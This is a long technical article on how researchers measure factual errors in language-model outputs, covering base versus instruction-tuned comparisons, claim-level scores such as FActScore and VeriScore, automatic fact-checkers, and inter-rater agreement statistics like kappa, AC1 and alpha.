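Relying on the supplied text would earn a model a high score in a summarization test, but it can do harm when that text is false. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM’s Susceptibility to Misinformation* found that tuned models were significantly more likely than base models to accept misinformation presented by the user.

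The results are also dated, since all of the models are from 2022 or earlier. The best models already scored close to the maximum on CNN/DM, and Zhang and colleagues thought that evaluations of single-article news summaries might be reaching their limits.

### A second set of summaries, and a quiz

Another Stanford study, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), provides a partial check. It compared the largest GPT-3 with a tuned version older than the one in the handbag example, and also tested a much smaller tuned model, TextBabbage. The two studies share three authors, so they are not fully independent of each other, but both are independent of OpenAI.

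In one task, 39 crowd workers corrected model-written summaries of XSUM articles. Each prompt after the first contained the worker's own corrected summaries as examples. The researchers then picked 100 articles and had other workers, three per summary, judge whether everything in the model's original summary followed from the article. These workers accepted 57% of GPT-3's summaries and 65% of the tuned version's. The tuned model again led by 8 points, but neither gap is statistically significant. Two small gaps in the same direction are weak evidence that tuning improved faithfulness a little, beyond making the model attempt the task.

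These scores are low even though people had corrected most of the examples. The first prompt in each session may have contributed to this. Its example pairs a report about a fatal fire in Halifax with a summary that places the fire in "a flat", although the report mentions only a "property".

TextBabbage had the highest faithfulness score in the study by a wide margin, at 89%. It also copied the most, in passages averaging 16.1 words, compared with 4.2 for the large tuned model and 4.9 for GPT-3. Yet when workers corrected the summaries until they were satisfied with them, they changed TextBabbage's the most and the large tuned model's the least.

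Lee and colleagues also ran a quiz, which comes closer to testing truth about the world. They gave 342 crowd workers multiple-choice questions on subjects including nutrition, chemistry and US foreign policy. Each worker answered half the questions with help from one model and was told not to use a search engine. Workers answered correctly 69% of the time with the large tuned model and 48% with GPT-3, a statistically significant difference.

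The quiz scored people's final answers, so the 21-point gap is not a difference in the models' error rates. GPT-3 received only what the worker typed, with no examples, and workers needed about 2.7 queries per question to get something useful from it, compared with 1.8 for the tuned model. One worker found that typing the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", worked better than asking a question. When the researchers gave the models the quiz questions word for word, GPT-3 was the most accurate of the four models tested on US foreign policy. Some of its users' wrong answers must therefore come from the difficulty of getting an answer out of it.

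The gap was smaller in a crossword task, where a player can check a suggested word against the grid. Players filled in 63% of the letters correctly with the tuned model and 55% with GPT-3, and this difference was not significant.

### Why people stopped rating base models

Base models soon became rare in human evaluations. In June 2023, Wang, Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a large comparison of ways to tune LLaMA, Meta's family of base models. They included plain LLaMA in tests with fixed answers, but left it out when GPT-4 judged replies to open-ended requests because of its "little instruction-following ability without further prompt engineering". Their human evaluation, in which 18 raters compared three pairs of tuned models on 332 requests, had no base model either. The raters could look things up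 online and were to accept a reply only if it had no significant errors, so including plain LLaMA could have revealed something about how tuning affects accuracy.

Leaving base models out of human ratings is understandable, because few people use them directly and rating a list of repeated questions is not very informative. But getting usable answers from them took only modest prompt engineering. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote a single prompt with a short description of an assistant's role and three example answers in the style of a chatbot. They put it before every request to a base model and compared the replies with those of the tuned version. They concluded that the prompted base model did better overall for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, the stronger two of the three base models they tested, and reported that people's comparisons of paired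 replies supported this.

That conclusion concerns overall quality, and the examples were designed to be appealing, with numbered lists and friendly closing summaries. For factuality, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues relied on GPT-4, which scored each reply from 1 to 5. Its average scores were:

| | Base, instruction only | Base, three examples | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
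| Llama-2-70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.50 | 4.29 |

The pattern resembles the CNN/DM result but covers newer models and a much wider range of requests. Examples closed most of the gap for the weakest model and put the base version slightly ahead for the other two. In one case, the Mistral base model correctly said that Facebook had changed its name to Meta, while the tuned version said it had not. Human raters checked samples of GPT-4's explanations for its scores and approved 94.1% of them. This is reassuring, but agreeing with an explanation takes less effort than looking up every claim in a reply, and a rater may not know that an explanation has missed an error.

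*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) calls human annotation the "gold standard" for finding hallucinations but describes it as slow and expensive. It instead uses a judge model, which is given other summaries of the same article with human-marked errors before it grades a new one. People mark the errors once, and the judge can then grade summaries from any number of models.

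Software was a poor substitute for human raters in the earlier summarization tests. ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with a reference summary, tended to rank the less faithful models higher on XSUM because the references themselves were unfaithful. Judge models are better at this, so researchers can now reserve human raters for judging preference. In *BLEUBERI* (2025), for example, people compared replies from two tuned versions of a model and found them about equally good, while the program VeriScore estimated how many of the claims were correct.

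No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people rate a base model and its tuned version on the same prompts. Researchers still compare the two, but usually with automatic scoring, and several recent results favour base models. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), a base model completing sentences beat its tuned version answering through a chat interface on every type of fact tested. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, gave models retrieved documents to answer from and found that the base versions did 20% better on average. The handbag study, which also had models answer from a supplied text, found the opposite when the models were given no examples.

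Human raters could help explain such results, since they can tell a wrong fact from a correct one written in a form the software did not expect. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), which compares the two kinds of model on mathematics and medical calculations, includes answers that its researchers checked by hand. Both automatic graders they examined had marked such answers inconsistently.

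## Counting errors claim by claim in long answers

A single yes-or-no label works fairly well for a three-sentence summary. But a longer answer may contain 30 claims or more, and the label shows only whether any of them is wrong. If each claim is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n claims are correct is pⁿ. At 95% accuracy, this is 60% for an answer with 10 claims and 21% for one with 30, so the longer answers look much worse even though their claims are equally reliable. The label also hides large differences between models. With 30 claims per answer, a model with 80% accuracy would write a fully correct answer 0.1% of the time and a model with 90% accuracy 4% of the time, so almost every answer from either model would be labeled incorrect.

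Researchers who study long answers usually label each claim and report factual precision, the share of claims that are correct or supported. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested the best-known method, FActScore, on short biographies.

### How FActScore works

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, drawing evenly from five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They prompted each system with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name, and excluded refusals to answer.

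InstructGPT then split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Annotators corrected the list, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia that lists three television shows became eight atomic facts, including "She has appeared in Maalaala Mo Kaya" and "Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show".

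A second group of annotators labelled the facts. They were freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour qualification test. They first set aside irrelevant facts, then checked the rest against English Wikipedia and labelled each one supported or not supported. Irrelevant facts included those that had nothing to do with the person and those that depended on an earlier, unsupported fact. For example, Wikipedia did not support the claim that Garcia appeared in Maalaala Mo Kaya, so the annotator marked the fact that Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show as irrelevant.

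For an answer y, let S(y) be the number of supported facts and A(y) the number of all facts. Then

FActScore = the average of S(y)/A(y) over the answers in which the model responds.

Every answer has the same weight, however many facts it contains. These are the results from human annotation:

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
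| Facts per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Agreement between annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

Annotation cost about $4 per biography, and only 10% of the biographies had a second annotator. PerplexityAI could search the web, so it could have scored close to 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page.

The published scores evidently include irrelevant facts in the total. For InstructGPT, 42.3% of the labels were "supported", 43.2% "not supported" and 14.0% "irrelevant", and the other 0.5% were abstentions. Dividing 42.3 by 99.5, the share left after abstentions, gives the published 42.5%. Without the irrelevant facts, the three scores would be roughly 49%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI's score would rise the most, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

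The score excludes abstentions. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure, so a model can raise its average by declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of prompts answered and the number of facts per answer alongside the score.

None of the three systems was a base model, nor was any model that Min and colleagues later scored with software. The FActScore study therefore provides a way to count errors but no evidence about how tuning affects them. FLAME, a later training experiment, used the same measure on base and tuned models.

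### Why a longer answer can score lower

Suppose one answer contains 30 claims, of which 24 are supported, and another contains 10, of which 9 are supported. The long answer scores 80% with 6 errors, and the short one scores 90% with 1 error. But the long answer gives the reader 15 more supported claims.

The two answers could come from the same model with the same knowledge. If the model adds 20 claims to the 10 in the short answer, and 15 of the new claims are supported, its precision on the additions is 75% and its overall score drops to 80%. Any addition that is less accurate than the answer so far lowers the score, even if most of it is true.

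Additions probably tend to be less accurate. In all three systems, Min and colleagues found much lower precision towards the end of a biography. They suggest that a biography usually begins with facts that are common in the pretraining data, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. *ANAH*, a dataset of answers in English and Chinese with a label for each sentence, provides some evidence that errors lead to more errors. In English, 58.5% of sentences that followed an error also contained one, compared with 14.6% of sentences with no error before them. However, the dataset combines answers from GPT-3.5, which had a reference document, with answers from a weaker model that did not, so errors would cluster in the weaker model's answers even if one never caused another.

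Models tuned from the same base model can write answers of very different lengths. Alpaca and Vicuna are both tuned versions of LLaMA. When Min and colleagues used software to check 500 biographies, about 40% of the facts were supported for the 7-billion-parameter version of each model. Alpaca wrote 17.4 facts per answer, roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported, while Vicuna wrote 45.6, roughly 18 supported and 27 unsupported. Vicuna therefore made more than twice as many errors per answer at about the same precision.

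Precision alone rewards a model for saying little. A biography that consisted only of the person's nationality would usually score 100%. To correct for this, researchers also measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. The difficulty is deciding how many facts an answer should include. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use a measure called F1@K, which sets a target of K supported claims. For an answer with S supported claims out of C in total,

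precision P = S/C, recall R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

The long answer in the example scores 0.89 whether K is 9 or 24. The short answer scores 0.95 with K = 9 but only 0.53 with K = 24, so which answer scores higher depends on K.

This problem also occurs with real models. On LongFact, a set of prompts covering 38 topics, *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models compared, at 92.8%, but its F1@K score with K = 64 was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 wrote 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while another wrote 16.0 and scored 56.0. They attribute the first version's lower score to its recall.

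K often depends on the other models in the comparison. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets it to the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers on a topic. Adding several tuned models that give long answers could then raise K and lower a base model's score without any change in its answers.

A better target is a list of facts that a good answer should contain. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compiled such lists from popular Reddit answers and the verified claims of four leading models, and found that the models with the highest precision did not always have the highest recall. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) extract the facts from documents retrieved for each question and can weight them by importance, so that missing a central fact lowers the score more than missing a minor one. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had slightly higher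 recall than GPT-4o mini (44.4% against 42.6%) but much lower precision (28.6% against 38.6%), and it wrote over 50% more claims. Jafari and colleagues conclude that longer answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality. Their precision figures are low partly because they check claims only against the retrieved documents, so the figures don't measure how often the models are wrong.

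### What counts as one claim

Two reasonable ways of counting claims can give very different scores for the same sentence. Suppose a model writes "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California", but with the wrong year. If the founder, year and place count as separate claims, two of the three are supported. Song and colleagues count the whole sentence as one claim because it describes a single event, so the answer scores 0 out of 1.

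Splitting answers finely can also produce trivial claims. SAFE, a widely used program that checks claims with Google Search, turned one sentence into "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two versions of the claim that it is one of the best such museums. Another of its claims was "3.2 is a number". Trivial truths like these raise precision without informing the reader. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran several checkers on the same answers in *ElementCheck*. SAFE found an average of 94 claims per answer, while the program VeriScore found 34. The number of errors counted per answer therefore depends heavily on which program split the answer.

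Splitting an answer into claims can also change its meaning. From an answer about gold, SAFE extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" but left out the condition that demand for gold jewellery would have to disappear. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from tuned models' answers, and 12.7% were incomplete. About half of those lacked a condition. Claims about cause and effect are also easy to lose. If an answer states that a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation, a checker can confirm both the title and the reputation without testing whether the title contributed to the reputation.

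Reports differ widely on how well answers are split into claims because they use different standards. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a hand check of 410 claims extracted by a language model. Only one misstated the original answer, and 13 made no sense without context. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, found fault with 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from a single answer, but they also objected to claims that were repetitive, subjective or vague, which can be useless for counting errors even when they match the answer.

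Some newer methods split answers less finely. *TriQua* (2026) keeps each basic fact together with its qualifiers. ElementCheck starts from whole sentences and examines the parts separately only when a sentence has a complicated structure.

### Claims that are unsupported but not false

Some sentences contain nothing to verify. SAFE extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "I am 1000% better" as claims to check, and neither is likely to appear in a search result. Song and colleagues built VeriScore to skip opinions, advice and fiction. Three annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. VeriScore extracted about two verifiable claims per sentence from biographies, 0.9 from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT and 0.03 from short stories.

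How a program scores unverifiable text could bias a comparison between base and tuned models. Tuned models often add advice, encouragement or remarks such as "I hope my reply is helpful", which *ANAH* labels "no fact". Counting such remarks as unsupported claims lowers the tuned model's precision for a reason unrelated to factual errors.

Other claims are true, or may be true, but are missing from the reference source. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about obscure people and found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. This suggests that about a tenth of the claims in that group were wrongly counted as errors, though a sample of 30 is too small for a precise figure.

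Annotators can settle fewer claims when they see only short extracts from search results. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims this way. The search results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, so the 45% of claims that lacked support should not all be counted as errors. One inconclusive claim was that a journal had published in 2019 a systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine, which is too general to verify without knowing which review is meant.

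Unsupported claims deserve some suspicion, since a model that invents details will often invent ones that no source mentions. But counting them together with contradicted claims puts obscure truths in the same category as falsehoods. This would exaggerate the errors of a tuned model that gives more detail than its base model, if the source covers those details less well.

### Marking sentences and words

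Annotators can also label whole sentences instead of separate claims. In *ANAH*, they give each sentence one of four labels: no hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable or no fact. They also identify the relevant passage in a reference document and correct the errors. This takes a person about 20 minutes per answer, so GPT-4 drafted the annotations and people revised them. The dataset covers about 12,000 sentences.

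Sentence labels avoid the problem of bad splitting, but like whole-answer labels, though to a lesser degree, they can apply one verdict to a mix of true and false claims. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. In one *ANAH* example, a sentence credits the mathematician Omar Khayyam with work on number theory and contributions to the decimal system. The annotation removes only the part about the decimal system, yet the whole sentence counts as unverifiable.

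Annotators can also highlight the exact words that are wrong, which is called span labelling. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that people often agree that there is an error but not on where it begins and ends. One annotator might mark a noun, another the full phrase and a third the whole sentence. In the Chinese part of the Mu-SHROOM dataset, the majority labels for one answer cover only the first two of the three characters in the word for "producer".

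Liu, Chen and colleagues asked 40 people to correct 150 Mu-SHROOM answers in a word processor and treated the deleted text as the errors. Agreement on which tokens were wrong averaged 0.756, compared with 0.462 for the original span labels. The number of tokens per answer marked by at least half of the annotators rose from 195 to 269, and the number marked by every annotator rose from 30 to 157.

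Some of this improvement may have come from better tools. The rewriters could use Google or GPT-4o, while the original annotators used Wikipedia. Each answer also had four rewriters, compared with up to six annotators, which made unanimous agreement easier.

Rewriting an answer to correct it also leaves the number of errors unclear. One answer said that David Sandberg's first film was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant changed the title to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but this was irrelevant once the title had changed. Counting deleted words would make the sentence another error, whereas FActScore's annotators would probably have marked it irrelevant.

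### Software that counts the errors

Checking thousands of biographies by hand is expensive at $4 each, so Min and colleagues built a program to estimate FActScore. It uses InstructGPT's list of atomic facts without human corrections. For each fact, it retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and has a language model label the fact true or false. One version adds a second test, which hides each token of the fact in turn and uses another model to estimate how likely that token is. This version accepts a fact only if it passes both tests.

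In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) replaced the commercial models in this program with open ones. The table compares the human scores with scores from two of the original checkers and two of the newer ones.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA with the second test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
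| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

All four checkers ranked the systems correctly, but their estimates of the gaps differ. The gap between InstructGPT and PerplexityAI was 29 points in the human ratings and 15 in Olmo's.

Min and colleagues report that their program comes within 2 points of the human scores, but only when the best version is chosen for each system. The LLaMA version with the second test was very close for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. The average can also be close when many individual labels are wrong. Without the second test, the LLaMA version came within 0.1 points of the human score for PerplexityAI because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections almost cancelled out, but its F1 score for identifying individual unsupported facts was only 51 out of 100.

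Lage and Ostermann also report a correlation above 0.99 between their program, OpenFActScore, and the original one across ten models. This doesn't measure agreement with human raters, and two programs can correlate highly while giving very different scores. For the same set of GPT-4 biographies, the two versions of the original program gave 73.1% and 59.9%, and OpenFActScore gave 50.1%.

Checking is easier when a task has a definite source of truth. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) built separate checkers for nine tasks in *HALOGEN*. One looks up the Python packages a model uses in the official package index, and another looks up its citations in a database of scientific papers. The citation checker catches invented papers but misses real papers cited for something they do not say. Three of the other checkers rely on language models, and the researchers compared 100 labels from each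 with their own. Agreement was 91% for summaries, 92% for simplified texts and 83% for questions about meetings between historical figures who could never have met. Their "utility score" gives a model zero for declining a question it should answer, so the model is not rewarded for abstaining.

Programs that check answers to open-ended questions usually search the web. SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one to make sense alone, removes those it classifies as irrelevant and checks the rest with Google Search. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences as context, so it skips the rewriting step. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to check 400 GPT-4o answers this way with commercial models, about $2.60 per answer, before training smaller models to do the checking.

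Wan and colleagues compared these programs with human annotation of 400 long answers. The human labels gave an average F1 score of 0.792. VeriScore gave 0.899 and SAFE 0.960, so both rated the answers as more accurate than people did. The team's own program, FaStfact, gave 0.780, but it may have had an advantage, because annotators apparently started from its list of claims and corrected it. Its errors also partly cancel out in the average. It scored biographies too high, at 0.677 compared with 0.522 from people, and another set of long answers too low, at 0.774 compared with 0.889.

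Wang, Du and colleagues turned these annotations into labels for 5,020 sentences and tested how well programs reproduced them. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences that a program accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. Guessing would score 50%. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, SAFE scored 53% to 59% across the five sources of answers, VeriScore 68% to 70%, and ElementCheck 64% to 74%. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading because most of the sentences are supported. A simplified version of ElementCheck labelled 79% of sentences correctly but identified only 16% of the unsupported ones.

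Replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-5.1 raised the share of unsupported sentences that the full version of ElementCheck caught from 56% to 80%. But it also raised the share of supported sentences that ElementCheck wrongly rejected from 13% to 33%.

If a checker makes mistakes equally often on both models' answers, the measured difference between the models shrinks, as it does with human raters. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by 2B − 1, where B is the checker's balanced accuracy. ElementCheck with GPT-4o mini has a balanced accuracy of 71%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 4. SAFE typically scores 55% in this test, so the same gap would appear as 1. Testing whether a checker makes more mistakes on a base model's answers than on its tuned version's would require human labels for both, but the FActScore annotations don't cover any base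 models.

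## How far raters agree about factual errors

People who check the same text for factual errors often flag different ones, yet researchers who test error-counting software usually treat human labels as the truth. Published agreement figures range from about zero to over 90%, and much of that variation comes from the choice of statistic and how common errors were in the data.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and AC1

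Suppose two raters read the same 100 answers and label each one as containing a factual error or not. They agree that 2 answers contain an error and that 88 do not. Each rater also flags 5 answers that the other accepts.

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that both raters label the same way. Here it is 90%, but each rater flagged only 7 answers. If each had picked 7 at random, they would still have agreed about 87% of the time, because both would have left most answers unflagged.

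Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₐ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (Pₐ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The chance level, Pₑ, depends on how often each rater uses each label. In the example, Pₑ = 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87, so kappa is about 0.23.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different Pₑ. With two labels and an average share q of answers flagged, Pₑ = 2q(1 − q). In the example this is 0.13, so AC1 is about 0.89. The rationale for AC1 is that careful raters accept most answers because most answers are fine, yet kappa counts nearly all of that agreement as chance. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports Gwet's view that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5.

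The two statistics differ so much, at 0.23 and 0.89, because errors are rare. If both raters had flagged the same 45 answers and both had accepted another 45, agreement would still be 90%, but both statistics would be 0.80.

Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha when a study has more than two raters, some raters skipped some answers, or the labels form a scale. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 0.24 in the example, so rare errors lower it about as much as they lower kappa.

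Many papers describe kappa with verbal bands that run from "slight" to "almost perfect". The worked example would count as "fair" by its kappa and "almost perfect" by its AC1. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that the bands' creators called them arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1.

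Real data show the same pattern. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 points from human- and AI-written reviews of research papers were correct. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), two raters checked question-and-answer pairs for a medical test in Bangla. The last column of the table gives the chance that a second rater flags an item the first has flagged, calculated from the other figures by assuming that both raters flag equally often.

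| | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Second rater also flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, rare errors | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 | 29% |
| Example, common errors | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Points by human reviewers | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 | about 20% |
| Points by AI reviewers | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 | about 54% |
| *BanTMedQA* | 90.4% | −0.01 | 0.89 | about 4% |

Each *BanTMedQA* rater rejected 5% of the pairs, and two people rejecting 5% at random would have agreed about as often as these raters did. *BanTMedQA* attributes its low kappa to a known paradox in which kappa falls sharply when one label dominates. That explanation is fair, but the raters also almost never rejected the same pair, which the AC1 of 0.89 does not show.

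Raters could get a high AC1 even if one of them never looked for errors. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate, but their own data are a reason for caution. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or communities, and AC1 was 0.88 even though one evaluator had labelled all 57 "individual". The rare label is the one that matters for counting errors, so kappa or alpha is more informative, though both are imprecise when only a few answers contain errors.

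### Agreement in annotation projects

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly 18,000 answers, news summaries and business descriptions that six tuned models wrote from supplied text. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields independently marked hallucinations in each response. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked spans.

Niu and colleagues don't correct these percentages for chance, but 43% of the responses contained a hallucination, so chance explains less of the agreement than it would if hallucinations were rare. If 91.8% is the share of responses that got the same yes-or-no verdict, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.83. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checking a language model's annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067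 because they marked almost every annotation as correct.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used harder material: summaries by ten tuned models, with automatic hallucination detectors disagreeing on most of the summaries. Most of the 11 annotators specialized in hallucination detection. Besides "unwanted" hallucinations, they could mark "benign" ones, which are missing from the source but supported by common knowledge or logic, and "questionable" ones, on which people might reasonably differ. Each summary as a whole received the worst label given to any part of it.

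Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.748 when Bao and colleagues compared only consistent summaries with unwanted hallucinations. It was 0.679 when they counted benign hallucinations as consistent, and 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third category. They measured all three after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. When the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

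The choice of labels also changes which model looks better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower rate than Llama 3.1 8B when only unwanted hallucinations were counted (49% against 54%), and a higher rate when benign and questionable ones were included (84% against 80%). With only 66 summaries per model, chance could explain either gap, but Claude's rise from 49% to 84% comes entirely from the broader definition.

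In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) studied diffusion language models, which generate many tokens in parallel instead of from left to right. Their main tests used base models, with a language model as the judge. To check the judge, three annotators with a background in language processing labelled 100 short answers to factual questions, 100 responses to questions about things that don't exist, and 300 claims from long answers. The annotators' majority vote matched the judge 84% to 91% of the time, depending on the task.

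Guo and Tan report kappas between 0.68 and 0.81 for the three tasks, but they don't make clear whether these measure agreement among the annotators or between the annotators and the judge. The sample was balanced across outcomes, so kappa would probably be lower on a natural sample in which one outcome was much more common. Their overall kappa of 0.74 and the alpha of 0.748 from *FaithBench* measure different things, even though the values are close.

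Agreement was much lower in *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026). Medical professionals, students training for medical careers, and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, section by section. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time, but alpha was 0.15. When one annotator flagged a section, a second flagged it only 23% of the time. Annotators agreed unanimously on 77% of the 1,741 sections that more than one person checked, but they all saw an error in only six.

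The published record probably makes agreement look better than it is. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Agreement was high in 20, medium in 15 and low in 2, and the other 27 reported no figure. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers with poor agreement chose not to report it. The reported figures are often raw percentages, like those for FActScore's atomic facts, and these percentages cannot be compared with a kappa or an alpha.

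### Why raters disagree

Unclear definitions are one cause of disagreement between raters. Schmidtová and colleagues report that five evaluations gave no definition of hallucination, and only six gave annotators examples. One definition was "no stuff that is not factual". In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people grading answers to riddles agreed fairly well on the score but less on the type of error (kappa 0.41), mostly because the guideline left room for interpretation.

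A rule can settle this kind of dispute even if raters get no better at noticing errors. Niu and colleagues counted it as a hallucination when a restaurant's record left a field blank and the model treated the blank as "no". They also counted details that might be true but weren't in the source. They gave both kinds of case an extra tag, so researchers who define hallucination differently can recount.

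Raters may also lack the evidence they need. In a pilot run for *FaithBench*, annotators struggled with European sports terms, and some source passages contradicted themselves. Bao and colleagues removed such passages.

The medical study provides some evidence that looking things up helps. Cecil and Freedman asked professional fact checkers to review disputed sections. They initially said that 35% needed research, and after searching they reached a verdict on about nine-tenths of those. Among the original annotators, AI researchers caught 37% of the errors that later reviewers confirmed, students 22% and medical professionals 12%. The AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. However, the groups labelled different sets of answers, so these figures don't fairly compare using sources with relying on expertise.

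Sometimes the right label is unclear. Reliable medical sources disagree on whether the flu virus survives on surfaces for 24 hours or 48, so two raters can check the same claim carefully and reach different verdicts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in more general text labelling, where crowdworkers were more divided on texts that had also split trained coders. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the texts. Training raters would not remove that disagreement, but a label like "questionable" at least records it.

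Carelessness can also reduce agreement. For *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each judged 200 answers, including 15 control items. The researchers compared the experts' labels on the control items and dropped one expert as an outlier. Such checks seem uncommon, as only 22 of the 64 evaluations in the survey described any quality assurance.

The evidence that training raters improves agreement is weaker. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, crowdworkers agreed less with trained coders than the coders did with each other. Training may explain the difference, but the coders may also have differed from the crowdworkers in other ways, and the task wasn't finding factual errors. The *FaithBench* annotators had expertise and a pilot run to agree on definitions, yet before discussion they still sometimes agreed no more than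 chance would predict. Discussion clearly raised their agreement, perhaps by pointing out errors that one person had missed or by letting the more confident person prevail, although Bao and colleagues told annotators not to change their judgments if they were sure.

Adjudication, in which another person decides disputed cases, produces a single label, but a second adjudicator might choose a different one. Cecil and Freedman gave some disputed sections to two general practitioners each. The pairs agreed 81% of the time, mostly that there was an error, but alpha was 0.05. Pairs of fact checkers, who had to look for evidence, agreed only 67% of the time. These were all difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary text might be higher.

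### Raters can agree and still be wrong

Two raters can agree perfectly because neither noticed any errors. Cecil and Freedman had GPT-5 search the same medical answers for errors that all the annotators had missed, then sent its findings and the annotators' disagreements to the adjudicators. An individual annotator caught only about 20% of the sections that the resulting labels marked as containing errors.

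The share of GPT-5's flags that were correct depended heavily on the reference labels. When the researchers used only sections on which all annotators agreed, 2% of the sections GPT-5 flagged counted as errors. When they included the adjudicators' decisions, the figure was 90%. The adjudicators judged most of the apparent false alarms to be real errors that the annotators had unanimously accepted.

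The 20% figure probably underestimates what people notice. The annotators did not have to verify citations, while the practitioners were told that a nonexistent publication could count as a minor error. The practitioners also saw comments from GPT-5 and the annotators, and if they had seen no error or were unsure, they had to judge again "Assuming the comments are correct". The comments don't explain most of the result, because the practitioners had already found an error in 65% of their judgments before reading any.

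The original annotators of MedExpert, a separate medical dataset, also accepted some sections that contained errors. GPT-5 flagged 65 of the accepted sections, and adjudicators found errors in 51 of them. Some of these errors were outside what MedExpert's creators had set out to label, such as errors in minor claims unlikely to harm a patient.

Majority voting can make missed errors worse. If three raters each catch a share s of the errors, independently of one another, a majority catches

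3s² − 2s³.

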